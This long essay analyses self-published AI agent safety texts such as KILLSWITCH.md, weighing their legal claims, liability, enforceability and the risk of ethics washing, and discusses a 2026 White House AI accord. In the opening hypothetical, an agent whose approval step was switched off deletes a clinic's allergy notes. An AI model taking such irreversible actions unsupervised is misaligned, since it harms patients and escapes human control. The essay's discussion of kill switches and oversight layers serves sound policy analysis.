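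### A firm that ignores the checklist it advertises

Suppose an engineer publishes a safety checklist for AI agents, and one item requires an agent to get a person's approval before deleting data. A notice reads, "This is not a standard and binds nobody. Use it at your own risk." A software firm charges dental clinics $500 a month for an agent that tidies their records, and advertises that its agents follow the checklist. Clinics complain about interruptions, so the firm switches off the approvals but leaves the advertisement up. The agent then deletes a clinic's allergy notes. The clinic spends $60,000 restoring its records, and a patient has a severe reaction to an antibiotic.

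| Route | Who could act against the firm | What they would have to show | Does it matter that the author has no standing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The clinic | The firm promised to follow the checklist, broke the promise and caused the loss | No |
| Deception | The FTC, a state attorney general, perhaps the clinic | The advertisement was false and likely to mislead buyers | Very little |
| Negligence | The patient, perhaps the clinic | A reasonable firm would have required approval or taken another precaution, and this would have prevented the harm | Yes, but less because the firm adopted the checklist |
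| Statute | Probably nobody under the Texas or Colorado AI laws | – | Yes, if the firm wanted to use a safe harbour |

The clinic has a simple case if its contract names the checklist, but it may not recover much. Software contracts often limit damages, and a limit of one year's fees would allow it to recover only $6,000 of its $60,000 loss. If the firm made the claim only in its advertisement, the clinic could argue that the claim was part of the bargain, but the firm would probably point to a clause excluding promises made outside the signed document.

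A regulator could act on the advertisement even if the agent had never deleted anything, because the claim was false from the day the firm switched off the approvals. The FTC can protect small businesses as well as individuals. The EU directive covers only consumers, so a European clinic would have to rely on other rules.

The patient has no contract with the firm, so she would most likely sue for negligence. In California, her lawyer could ask the jury to treat the firm's adoption of the checklist as evidence of what due care required. In New York, the firm would reply that the checklist demanded more than reasonable care. In either state, she would need an expert to explain why agents should not delete medical records unsupervised. The firm could blame the clinic for keeping no backup or for not asking her about allergies.

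The state AI laws probably wouldn't apply. The Texas law is aimed at deliberate misuse, and Colorado's new one covers automated tools that influence important decisions about consumers. The Texas safe harbour wouldn't stop the patient's claim, because it protects companies only against actions under the Texas law, and a firm that had switched off a central safeguard could hardly claim substantial compliance.

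If the firm had followed the checklist and an accident had happened anyway, it could have cited its compliance as evidence of care. But a court would have had little reason to judge what was reasonable by one engineer's opinion. Ignoring a checklist it had advertised could therefore hurt the firm more than following it would have helped.

The engineer's disclaimer gives the firm almost no protection. The engineer declared that the checklist binds nobody, but the firm made its own promise. The disclaimer might help a little in the negligence case, where the firm could cite it to argue that the checklist was never a measure of reasonable care, but that argument would be awkward for a firm that had used the checklist to win customers.

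The disclaimer is more useful for the engineer, though the risk of liability was already low. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two readers needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to pick and eat wild mushrooms. An American appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. The leading English case on disclaimers is *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), in which a bank gave a reference for a customer "without responsibility" and an advertising agency lost money by relying on it. The House of Lords held that careless advice can create liability, but that the bank's disclaimer prevented it.

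Recognised bodies may be more exposed to liability than the engineer, because people have better reasons to rely on them. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's supreme court held that the association owed a duty of care to a patient who caught HIV from a transfusion in 1984. Blood banks across the country followed its standards, and it had not recommended a test that might have screened out the blood. An engineer who has no such influence and tells readers to use the checklist at their own risk is much less exposed.

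The disclaimer would not protect the engineer from a claim over statements the engineer knew to be false, and it would be much weaker if the engineer took money to inspect the firm's agent and declared it safe. In England, a business cannot use a notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. That rule could affect a consultant who publishes a checklist to attract clients. No court appears to have ruled on whether someone who publishes an AI safety checklist owes any duty to people harmed by someone else's agent.

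## What can a text with no body behind it not guarantee?

A free checklist usually comes with no guarantees, so its users have to check for themselves whether it is accurate and whether it works. *KILLSWITCH.md* is a good test case because its publisher, WellStrategic, makes specific claims that anyone can compare with the law and the file itself.

### Are the legal claims accurate?

The publisher lists the EU AI Act and laws in four American states as regulations that "require" the file, but none of them does. The publisher's claim is strongest for the AI Act, which does require a way to stop some AI systems. Under the European Commission's official text, *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. "As appropriate and proportionate", those people must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts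 it in a safe state.

Systems that screen job applicants count as high-risk, but an agent that writes code or books holidays usually does not. Article 14 also concerns a person's decision to halt the system, perhaps for a reason nobody foresaw, whereas the template lists conditions under which the agent should stop by itself, such as spending 50 dollars. The template gives a person no way to halt an agent that has stayed within its limits. The publisher's longer description of *KILLSWITCH.md* adds an "override" section, but this covers who may overrule the file's stopping rules, not who may order a stop.

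The publisher is less careful on its other sites. On Agentik.md, it presents "interrupt, pause or stop the system" as a quotation from Article 14 of the AI Act, which doesn't contain that phrase. The meaning is close enough that the error does little damage. A mistake in TERMINATE.md, a companion file about permanent shutdown, is more serious. The file cites Article 5 as the source of a duty to have procedures for withdrawing high-risk systems, but Article 5 lists banned AI practices and contains no such duty.

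The claims about American law are weaker still. According to the publisher, the laws in Colorado, California, Texas and Illinois "all reference" requirements for a kill switch and human override. The Colorado General Assembly's own summary of the state's 2024 act, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists impact assessments, risk management, notices to consumers and a chance to appeal to a human reviewer where technically feasible. An appeal is a form of human override, but it comes after a decision such as a refused loan. The summary lists no requirement for a way to shut a system down.

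AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025) summarises an act that creates a council and a testing programme, requires some disclosure of AI use to consumers, and lets the attorney general seek penalties. The summary doesn't mention a kill switch either. The Illinois law the publisher names, HB 3773, covers employers whose AI tools discriminate. The California law it names, the "Transparent AI Disclosure Act", does not appear to exist under that title. California does have an AI Transparency Act, which covers identifying AI-generated content, and SB 53, which doesn't require a kill switch.

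### Is the text up to date?

The home page gives 2 August 2026 as the date when "EU AI Act shutdown requirements take effect". That was the legal date when the publisher last updated the page, in March 2026. But the European Commission had already proposed amending the Act in November 2025, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was published on 24 July and postponed high-risk duties, including Article 14, to December 2027 and August 2028.

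A quick check could easily miss this change. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates. A developer who looked up when the Act applies would therefore seem to confirm the publisher's date, even though the duty to provide a stop procedure is one of the exceptions.

A copy of the page from 13 May 2026 still has the August date. The publisher could not have reported in May a law passed in July, and it may have corrected the page since. But the entry for Colorado was already out of date. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court had blocked enforcement of the 2024 act on 27 April. The governor signed its replacement on 14 May, the day after the copy. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (Goodwin,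 2026) explains that the new law drops the requirement for impact assessments, a requirement the publisher still cites on the home page.

These errors affect the reasons for adopting the file more than the file itself, since the template contains no legal dates. A developer who trusted the page might have rushed to finish a safeguard by August, sixteen months before the law would require it. That would waste some money but make nobody less safe. It would be worse if a duty took effect earlier than the date on the page, and the publisher has no obligation to correct that kind of error either.

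### What makes the agent stop?

The publisher writes that "the agent reads it on startup", but also describes the file as a convention and "not a library", with nothing to install. Both statements can be true only if somebody else has written software that opens the file and gives it to the agent. The publisher's comparison with AGENTS.md doesn't help. According to the third-party guide *AGENTS.md Standard*, OpenAI, Google, Cursor and others created AGENTS.md together, so it was not a stranger's text that OpenAI later adopted. These companies make coding agents and could build them to look for AGENTS.md.

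Even an agent that reads the file may be unable to follow it. A language model has no access to its own bill, so it can stop at 50 dollars only if other software reports what it has spent. The publisher's longer description also defines the limit as total spending on tokens, which is the cost of running the model, so an agent could buy a 2,000-dollar flight with a company card without exceeding it.

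Other lines are ambiguous. The template doesn't connect the triggers to the three levels of response, so when an agent reaches 50 dollars, one developer's software might slow it down and another's might shut it down. The 25 per cent error limit has no minimum number of attempts, so if an agent's first action fails, its error rate is 100 per cent and a literal reading would trigger a response at once.

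TERMINATE.md comes with sample Python code that leaves much of the work to the developer. The code calls six functions that the publisher never defines, including those that would stop operations, revoke passwords and keys, and preserve evidence. As printed, it would fail with an error before doing anything. Sample code often has such gaps, but this code also contradicts the text around it. The publisher states that deleting a lock file is "NOT sufficient" to restart an agent, because a person must first document the cause and fix it. The code checks only whether the lock file exists, so anyone who deleted it, including an agent with permission to delete files, could restart the system.

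A working kill switch normally acts on the agent from outside. In an example from TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch*, when a financial agent misroutes transactions, the switch disables it and blocks its access to other systems until someone restores a configuration known to work. This doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, which Munirathinam found unreliable once an agent had begun a task. TechTarget adds that there is no overarching design standard for such switches, so a developer who rejects *KILLSWITCH.md* can't simply turn to an official equivalent.

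### Who maintains the file, and who checks its users?

The publisher calls killswitch.md, the domain for sale, the "canonical home" of the specification. The template's third line directs readers there for the specification, so every project that copies the template unchanged carries the link. If the domain is sold, the buyer will decide what the link leads to, without any change to the projects' own files.

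An early copy of the *KILLSWITCH.md* specification, from March 2026, links to one GitHub repository and presents six files, while the May copy links to a different repository and presents twelve. Projects often move and grow, but users have no notice explaining which repository to follow. The parent site doesn't name anyone to ask, either, and has "Founder attribution coming soon" where a founder's name would normally appear.

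Nobody checks whether a project that displays the file follows it. The publisher calls the file auditable because Git, which tracks changes to a project, records every edit. But that record shows when somebody changed the spending limit in the file, not whether any software applies it. The publisher makes the same point about its competitors on Agentik.md, where it describes a company whose internal wiki gives a spending limit of 100 dollars while the code sets it at 500, and nobody notices. The same can happen with a KILLSWITCH.md file stored next to the code.

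A log of actual stops would be much better evidence. The longer description includes a section on such a log, which should record the time of each event, the trigger, the action taken and whether a person approved it. The template on the home page omits that section, so a developer who copies it gets the limits but no logging requirement. Even a complete log would have to be read by someone independent, which is an auditor's job when a company seeks certification to ISO/IEC 42001.

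### Who must do what?

The *Three Principles of AI Agents* contain no legal claims to check, but it is unclear whom they instruct. A method developed for company policies helps to show this. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) sorts a policy's statements by their effect on a particular reader. A statement may *request* or *demand* an action, or it may *encourage*, *discourage*, *refuse* or *allow* something the reader wants to do. "Demand" and "refuse" apply when the reader cannot work around the statement. The effect also depends on whether the reader knows of the text, can follow it and regards it as legitimate.

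One analysis of the April 2025 version of OpenAI's frontier safety framework examined its effect on the company's chief executive, its internal safety advisers and a board committee. It concluded that OpenAI requested evaluations of only a small minority of AI risks and demanded none. The chief executive could reject the advisers' recommendations or decide without them. According to the analysis, the only action the framework ruled out was the advisers blocking the chief executive's decisions.

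Some of this coding is debatable. Coggins and colleagues treat OpenAI's removal of the "medium" risk level from its framework as encouraging the release of medium-risk models, though "allowing" would be more natural. They also argue that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". A statute is also published as a document, so the difference between the two must be whether someone can act on a breach. OpenAI's board at least had the formal power to reverse a decision.

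The anonymous principles have nobody in that position. The table applies the method to six actions. It shows how the page describes each action for an agent, then how the action affects a developer who has come across the page.

| Action by the agent | As worded | In effect, for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Getting approval before an irreversible act | Demands | Requests |
| Seeking confirmation before editing files or changing settings | Requests | Requests |
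| Reading files, searching or drafting without asking | Allows | Allows |
| Extending its own permissions | Refuses | Discourages |
| Taking an action it cannot explain | Refuses | Discourages |
| Keeping a record that humans can audit | Demands | Requests |

The wording is much stronger than the effect. Every "must" on the page applies to "an agent", but an agent may never have received the text and may have no way to pause and ask. The developer could fix both problems, but the page gives her no instructions. It also doesn't identify who has to approve an action. If an agent is about to delete a calendar that five colleagues share, the approval might have to come from the person using the agent, from all five colleagues or from their employer. A developer can write software that blocks the deletion until a particular person agrees, but then her software stops the agent, rather than the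 page, and she has to decide who that person is.

Two careful developers could also read the same principle differently. The first principle lists "calling external APIs" (sending requests to another organisation's software) among the irreversible acts that need explicit approval. The classification below it allows an agent to search without asking. But an agent usually searches the web by calling an external API, so one developer could let it search freely while the other made the user approve every query.

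The principles about data also conflict. Under the second principle, an agent should not keep unnecessary data after finishing a task, but under the first it needs approval to delete data because deletion is irreversible. The third requires a record for auditors, but the second takes priority over it. Suppose an agent has sorted a clinic's appointments. The text would support a developer who keeps the patients' names in the log because an auditor would need them, and also one who removes them because the task is over and the second principle takes priority.

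Even the page's own example of an email can be read in two ways. If a user has dictated the address and the text and added "send it now", she may have given explicit approval, or the agent may still have to show her the message and wait for her to approve it. Nobody can settle the question, whereas ISO and IEC could settle a similar one about one of their standards.

### What defenders of such texts can reply

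An honest disclaimer tells readers how much checking they need to do. WellStrategic's press release on Barchart states clearly and correctly that the files do not guarantee compliance with any regulation and that companies should take qualified advice. The home page from which developers copy the template omits this disclaimer and tells them that the file "is how you document" compliance with kill-switch laws. The disclaimer is much less useful in the press release alone, because the developers who need it may not see it there, and it doesn't excuse an inaccurate account of the law.

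A stronger defence is that anyone may repair an open text. Under the MIT licence, a developer can correct the legal claims, define the error rate and publish the result without asking WellStrategic. If the domain disappears, existing copies will work as well as before. Robots.txt spread for decades without a formal owner, partly because it was simple enough to keep using without one. But a corrected copy helps only those who find it, and competing corrections could leave users less sure which version others mean when they say they follow the file.

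Recognised standards don't guarantee safety either. A company can hold a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 and still release a dangerous model. The official bodies were also late with their standards, which the EU gave as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Coggins and colleagues' reading of OpenAI's framework shows that having an organisation behind a text isn't enough on its own.

This reply is right about safety, but the difference in upkeep and interpretation remains. When the EU changed the AI Act, the Commission published a dated, consolidated text with the amended passages marked. Readers can still misunderstand that text, but they can tell which version they have and who is responsible for it.

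### Checks before relying on such a text

Most of the problems above take an afternoon to find. A developer who is thinking of using a self-published proposal could do the following:

1. Look up each law it cites on an official site, and read the particular article, including the date from which it applies. A lawyer should confirm anything that the company plans to rely on.
2. Compare the date of the last update with recent changes in those laws.
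3. Test every limit. For a spending cap, set it to one cent in a safe test environment and see whether the agent stops. If it carries on, nothing is applying the file.
4. Write a person's name or job title next to every "must". A rule with no name beside it will probably go unenforced.
5. Give two colleagues the same few borderline cases and ask them to apply the text separately. Where they disagree, write down the project's own interpretation.
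6. Save a dated copy, and replace any link to the author's site with a link to that copy.
7. When a supplier claims to follow the text, ask for the log of a real or test stop. A copy of the file proves only that the supplier has the file.

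## Can such proposals do harm?

Errors in a text like *KILLSWITCH.md* mostly hurt the developers who rely on it. Critics argue that voluntary texts also do wider harm: they weaken support for binding rules, they let companies look responsible without changing anything, and there are now so many that the good ones are hard to find.

### Do voluntary texts weaken support for laws?

Voters who worry about AI agents may want a law to restrain them. If they hear that AI companies have adopted a safety code, they may see the problem as smaller and a law as less worthwhile. Companies could therefore avoid a strict law by accepting a milder code.

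Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this idea on environmental rules. They ran experiments with voters, activists reached through the bird conservation group Audubon, and government officials to see how each group responded when firms set up voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The result is harder to dismiss than one found only among voters who had hardly thought about the subject, because activists follow it closely and officials help to make the rules.

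The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* offers a reason why companies would want every company to join. If they all adopt the same shallow measure, none loses ground to a competitor and all get some protection from political pressure. That protection may fail if somebody publicly denounces the measure as shallow.

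An outsider's proposal differs from these programmes because no company has promised anything. A voter will probably never hear that a stranger has put a checklist online, and if she does, it gives her little reason to think that anyone is dealing with the problem. The danger starts when companies adopt the checklist and advertise that they have. It is then industry self-regulation, and the experiments apply more directly.

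However, a mild alternative may reduce support for a strict rule even if no company has promised anything. In 2019 David Hagmann and colleagues reported that people supported a carbon tax less when they could also support a "nudge" that signed households up for green energy by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve. If the same is true of AI, authors can reduce the risk by stating what their text can't do and which problems still need a law. METR did something like this in 2023, when it presented voluntary policies as a testbed for regulation.

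All these experiments measured what people said they supported. None tracked a bill through a legislature, where lobbyists, party leaders and the news also matter, so they can't show how often a voluntary text has prevented a law.

### When soft law helps hard law, and when it gets in the way

METR's proposal and model cards show that voluntary texts can also lead to law. In *Hard vs. Soft Law*, Shaffer and Pollack (2010) offer a way to reconcile this with the crowding-out experiments by treating hardness as a matter of degree. A rule is harder if it is more precise, creates a stronger obligation, and gives a third party, such as a court, more power to interpret and apply it.

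Shaffer and Pollack describe three relationships between hard and soft law. As alternatives, the two suit different problems. Hard law makes a promise more credible because breaking it has worse consequences, while soft law is easier to negotiate and easier to change when the facts are uncertain. As complements, a soft text may prepare the way for a binding one or fill in its details later. Most earlier scholars described only these two relationships. Shaffer and Pollack add that hard and soft law can be antagonists, as when governments promote a new text to undermine an existing rule. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food, in which each side used international rules and guidelines to counter the other's.

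Shaffer and Pollack expect soft and hard law to work together when powerful states broadly agree on what they want, and to work against each other when those states disagree and each outcome would benefit some at the expense of others. Actors who can't get enough support for a binding rule may instead use a soft one to weaken a law they dislike. The two also note that legal texts don't act by themselves, so it is useful to ask what the people promoting a text want to achieve.

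Their theory is about states, so it needs some care when applied to companies and individuals, but it does explain why the same checklist could help or hinder a law. The checklist is a complement if a legislator uses it as a first draft, and an antagonist if a trade association cites it at a committee hearing as proof that the industry needs no law. Its author may have no say in how others use it.

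### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The government brokered this pledge, so it is not a self-published proposal, but it raises the same worry. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as inviting the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

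Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack into or gain unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work, and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both the team and the auditor.

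The accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method. Reports differ on how much the companies promised. Business Standard writes that they "committed" to working with an outside evaluator, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes an agreement to adopt safety policies with all four layers. But Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* quotes the sentence that introduces the layers, in which the signatories say only that they "believe each company should implement" them. The signatories use "will" at the end, where they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

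That critique was written by a former negotiator of national security agreements between the American government and companies, who points out that nobody could ever prove a company had broken a promise to "believe" something. A voter who reads that six companies have committed to outside audits may therefore think they have promised more than they have. If the experiments on environmental rules are a good guide, a modest text could weaken support for a law in this way. The six signatories also don't cover the whole industry, since Microsoft and Amazon are not among them.

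We can't conclude that the accord displaced a law without finding a bill that had enough support before 29 September and lost it because of the accord. Crowell & Moring report mounting calls for regulation, but they also report that in June the president had already chosen a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine the most capable models before release. His preference for voluntary measures therefore predates the accord, and could explain both the accord and the lack of a stricter federal rule.

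The accord also leaves existing laws in force, including California's SB 53. It could complement that law, which doesn't require an outside audit. Better evidence may come from the "Super Intelligence Force", a group of federal officials that the president announced on 4 October. The group is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The case for calling the accord an antagonist will be much stronger if the group cites it as a reason not to legislate, but the critics will have been wrong about this accord if the group uses the companies' standards as a draft for binding rules.

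### Do they let companies claim virtue cheaply?

A company is *ethics washing* when it uses ethical principles to improve its reputation without changing what it does. *The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) makes perhaps the best-known case that such principles do no good.

He first criticises their wording. Nobody objects to a principle like "well-being", but people disagree about what it requires. One declaration calls for AI to promote the well-being of all sentient creatures, but the computers that help some of them communicate and trade also produce carbon emissions that harm others. Even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as a contribution to sustainability. A company can define such vague terms to fit a product it has already designed.

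Munn also argues that much of the technology industry, which is supposed to apply the principles, has an unethical culture, and that universities train software engineers without much attention to ethics. A code that concerns only the product comes too late to fix either problem. He cites interviews at five companies developing AI, where everyone agreed that ethics was important but nobody said that their development practices took it into account. He also cites the trial in which the ACM's code of ethics made no difference to developers' answers, and concludes that developers did not change how they worked. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the trial tested only their answers to imagined dilemmas.

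Munn's other main complaint is that nothing happens to a company that ignores its principles. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 guidelines and, Munn reports, found that they had no means of enforcement and that economic incentives easily overrode them. The outside council that Google announced in 2019 to review its AI projects against its own principles had no power to stop any project. Munn concludes that principles are dangerous as well as useless, because they use up money and expertise that could go to something better.

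The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls a related practice *ethics shopping*, in which a developer picks from several frameworks whatever is easy to follow. Suppose a company sells an agent that deletes files without asking and keeps a log of what it deletes. One published text requires a person's approval before each deletion, while another requires only a log. The company adopts the second and announces that it follows an independent safety framework. Users' files are no safer than before, and because the announcement is true, the law against deception offers little help.

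Shaffer and Pollack cite the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance and effectiveness. *Compliance* means that behaviour matches a rule, whereas a rule is *effective* only if it changed the behaviour. In this case, the company complies fully with a text that had no effect on it. An outsider's text may be more useful for this purpose than the company's own, because it looks impartial.

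### The defence of guidelines

Defenders of guidelines accept some of Munn's examples but reject his conclusion. They argue that he picked weak guidelines and overlooked better ones, and that AI guidelines are still new and can improve.

Defenders of such proposals answer the charge of vagueness by saying that some disagreements come from the problem itself, not from careless drafting. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to flag people who are likely to default on a loan. In one group 50 of every 100 applicants would default, and in another 20 would. The system catches 80 per cent of future defaulters in both groups and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else, so by that measure it treats the groups equally. However, its flags are less reliable in the second group. It flags 45 of every 100 applicants in the first group, of whom 40 would default, so 89 per cent of those flags are right. In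 the second group it flags 24, of whom 16 would default, so only 67 per cent are right. The bank can't make the flags equally reliable without giving up the equal error rates, unless the system's predictions become perfect.

No wording can remove that conflict, but a good guideline can require the bank to choose a measure of fairness, explain the choice and publish it. Some existing guidelines work this way. One requires developers to balance accuracy against explainability, and advises that accuracy may matter more in healthcare and explainability more in policing. A requirement doesn't have to specify the technical solution to be usable, as long as someone who is not an ethicist can tell whether a developer has met it.

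Defenders say that a guideline is not supposed to enforce itself. They argue that a law can leave room for it, a company can make a public commitment that exposes it to liability, or manufacturers can certify themselves. Defenders compare self-certification to the CE mark, with which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements. But the CE mark is backed by law, and authorities can take a falsely marked product off the market, which is close to what Munn wanted.

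Defenders also point out that many guidelines already include Munn's own remedies, such as transparency, audits and talking to the groups that AI affects. Of 84 guidelines in one large survey, 73 mentioned transparency. That count is evidence against the charge that guidelines ignore these subjects, but it doesn't show whether companies became more transparent.

Munn's list of better approaches includes model cards, which counts against the claim that unenforced texts are useless, because model cards were also a voluntary proposal. The proposal was for a specific document, so anyone could see whether a developer had produced it. Munn's argument is therefore much more convincing against broad principles than against all unenforced texts.

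His claim about wasted resources also depends on whose time is used. If a company assigns its ethics staff to polish a statement of values when they could be testing a model, the loss may be serious. A volunteer who writes a checklist at the weekend takes no time from an audit team, though she may if she asks the team to read it.

The defence shows that a good guideline is possible. It is a weaker answer to ethics shopping, because a company looking for an easy text can ignore the good ones. Customers could make ethics shopping harder by asking what a company changed when it adopted a text. In the example of the agent that deletes files, an honest company would answer that it had changed nothing.

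### Are there too many?

Nobody knows how many such texts exist, because the number depends on what one counts. Anna Jobin and colleagues found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in 2019. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant counted more broadly in 2021 and found 634 soft-law programmes, most of them from 2017 to 2019. In 2023, Nicholas Kluge Corrêa led a review of 200 guidelines and policies. These figures don't show a trend, because the 2023 review used different criteria and didn't try to list everything.

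Gutierrez and Marchant also found that roughly three in ten of the programmes they counted publicly mentioned a mechanism for enforcement or implementation. That is a higher share than among Hagendorff's 22 guidelines, probably because Gutierrez and Marchant included certification schemes and professional codes as well as statements of principle. These mentions don't show whether anyone used the mechanisms.

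The texts are less varied than their number suggests. Jobin and colleagues found broad agreement on five principles (transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy) but large differences in what people meant by them. This may be a bad combination for a developer, who will find few new ideas in a sixth guideline after reading five but can't assume that it uses "fairness" in the same sense. Having many similar texts also gives a company more to choose from if it wants an undemanding one.

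Some variety is useful because a team that designs a model needs different advice from a hospital that buys one, and an executive needs different advice from a programmer. Competition can also improve the proposals if people can tell which are better, but comparing them takes time, and few people are paid to do it.

### When a framework takes a minute to write

All three of those searches ended before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Since then, anyone has been able to get a safety framework with numbered principles, definitions and a compliance table from a chatbot in about a minute. A long and orderly document used to be weak evidence that somebody had put days of thought into it, but it is now hardly any evidence of that.

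The time needed to read a proposal has not fallen nearly as much. A 5,000-word framework takes about 20 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and checking its legal claims may take an afternoon. A moderator who receives 100 of them and gives each only ten minutes will spend almost 17 hours. Moderators can use AI to sort submissions, but they still need to catch confident text that cites a law incorrectly.

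Several outlets have tightened their rules in response. arXiv, the site where most AI researchers post papers before peer review, announced in October 2025 that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them following peer review. It said that generative AI had made such papers fast and easy to write, and that its volunteer moderators could not keep up. In January 2026 it also stopped letting first-time authors qualify to submit with a university email address alone. They now generally need an endorsement from an established author.

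LessWrong, a forum where people often publish AI safety proposals, set out a policy in March 2025 on using AI to write posts. It let people use AI as a writing assistant but expected them to add substantial value, verify the information themselves and spend at least a minute on every 50 words. In August 2025, Wikipedia's editors agreed that administrators could quickly delete obviously AI-generated articles that no person had reviewed.

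These filters have drawbacks. A safety framework usually counts as a position paper, so a journal or conference must now accept it before its author can post it in arXiv's computer science section. Researchers from several leading AI companies posted their position paper on monitoring chains of thought in July 2025, three months before the change. If they had finished it that winter, they would probably also have had to wait for peer review. But they could easily have published it on a company's website and still found readers, which an unknown author can't count on.

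Rules that rely on style can also catch the wrong people. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61 per cent of the essays as AI-written, although they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors have changed since then, and human moderators may do better, but the people most likely to use AI to improve their English are also the most likely to be suspected.

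Letting anyone publish a proposal matters because institutions miss things. Martijn Koster needed only a mailing list to propose robots.txt. Munn wants developers to listen to children, migrants and others who are affected by AI but rarely consulted by companies. Few of these people have a professor who can endorse them. Allowing only established researchers to publish proposals would mean fewer bad ones, but it would also give more influence to the companies and universities that already dominate the discussion.

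It is reasonable for outlets to filter proposals, since a rejected author loses an audience but can still post the text on her own site. This is particularly true when a flood of weak submissions would bury a newcomer's good one anyway. How outlets filter matters more than whether they do. An outlet could ask what a proposal adds to the closest existing text and what happened when somebody tried it. An outsider with no institution can answer both questions. A chatbot can invent answers too, but a claimed test gives the moderator something to check.
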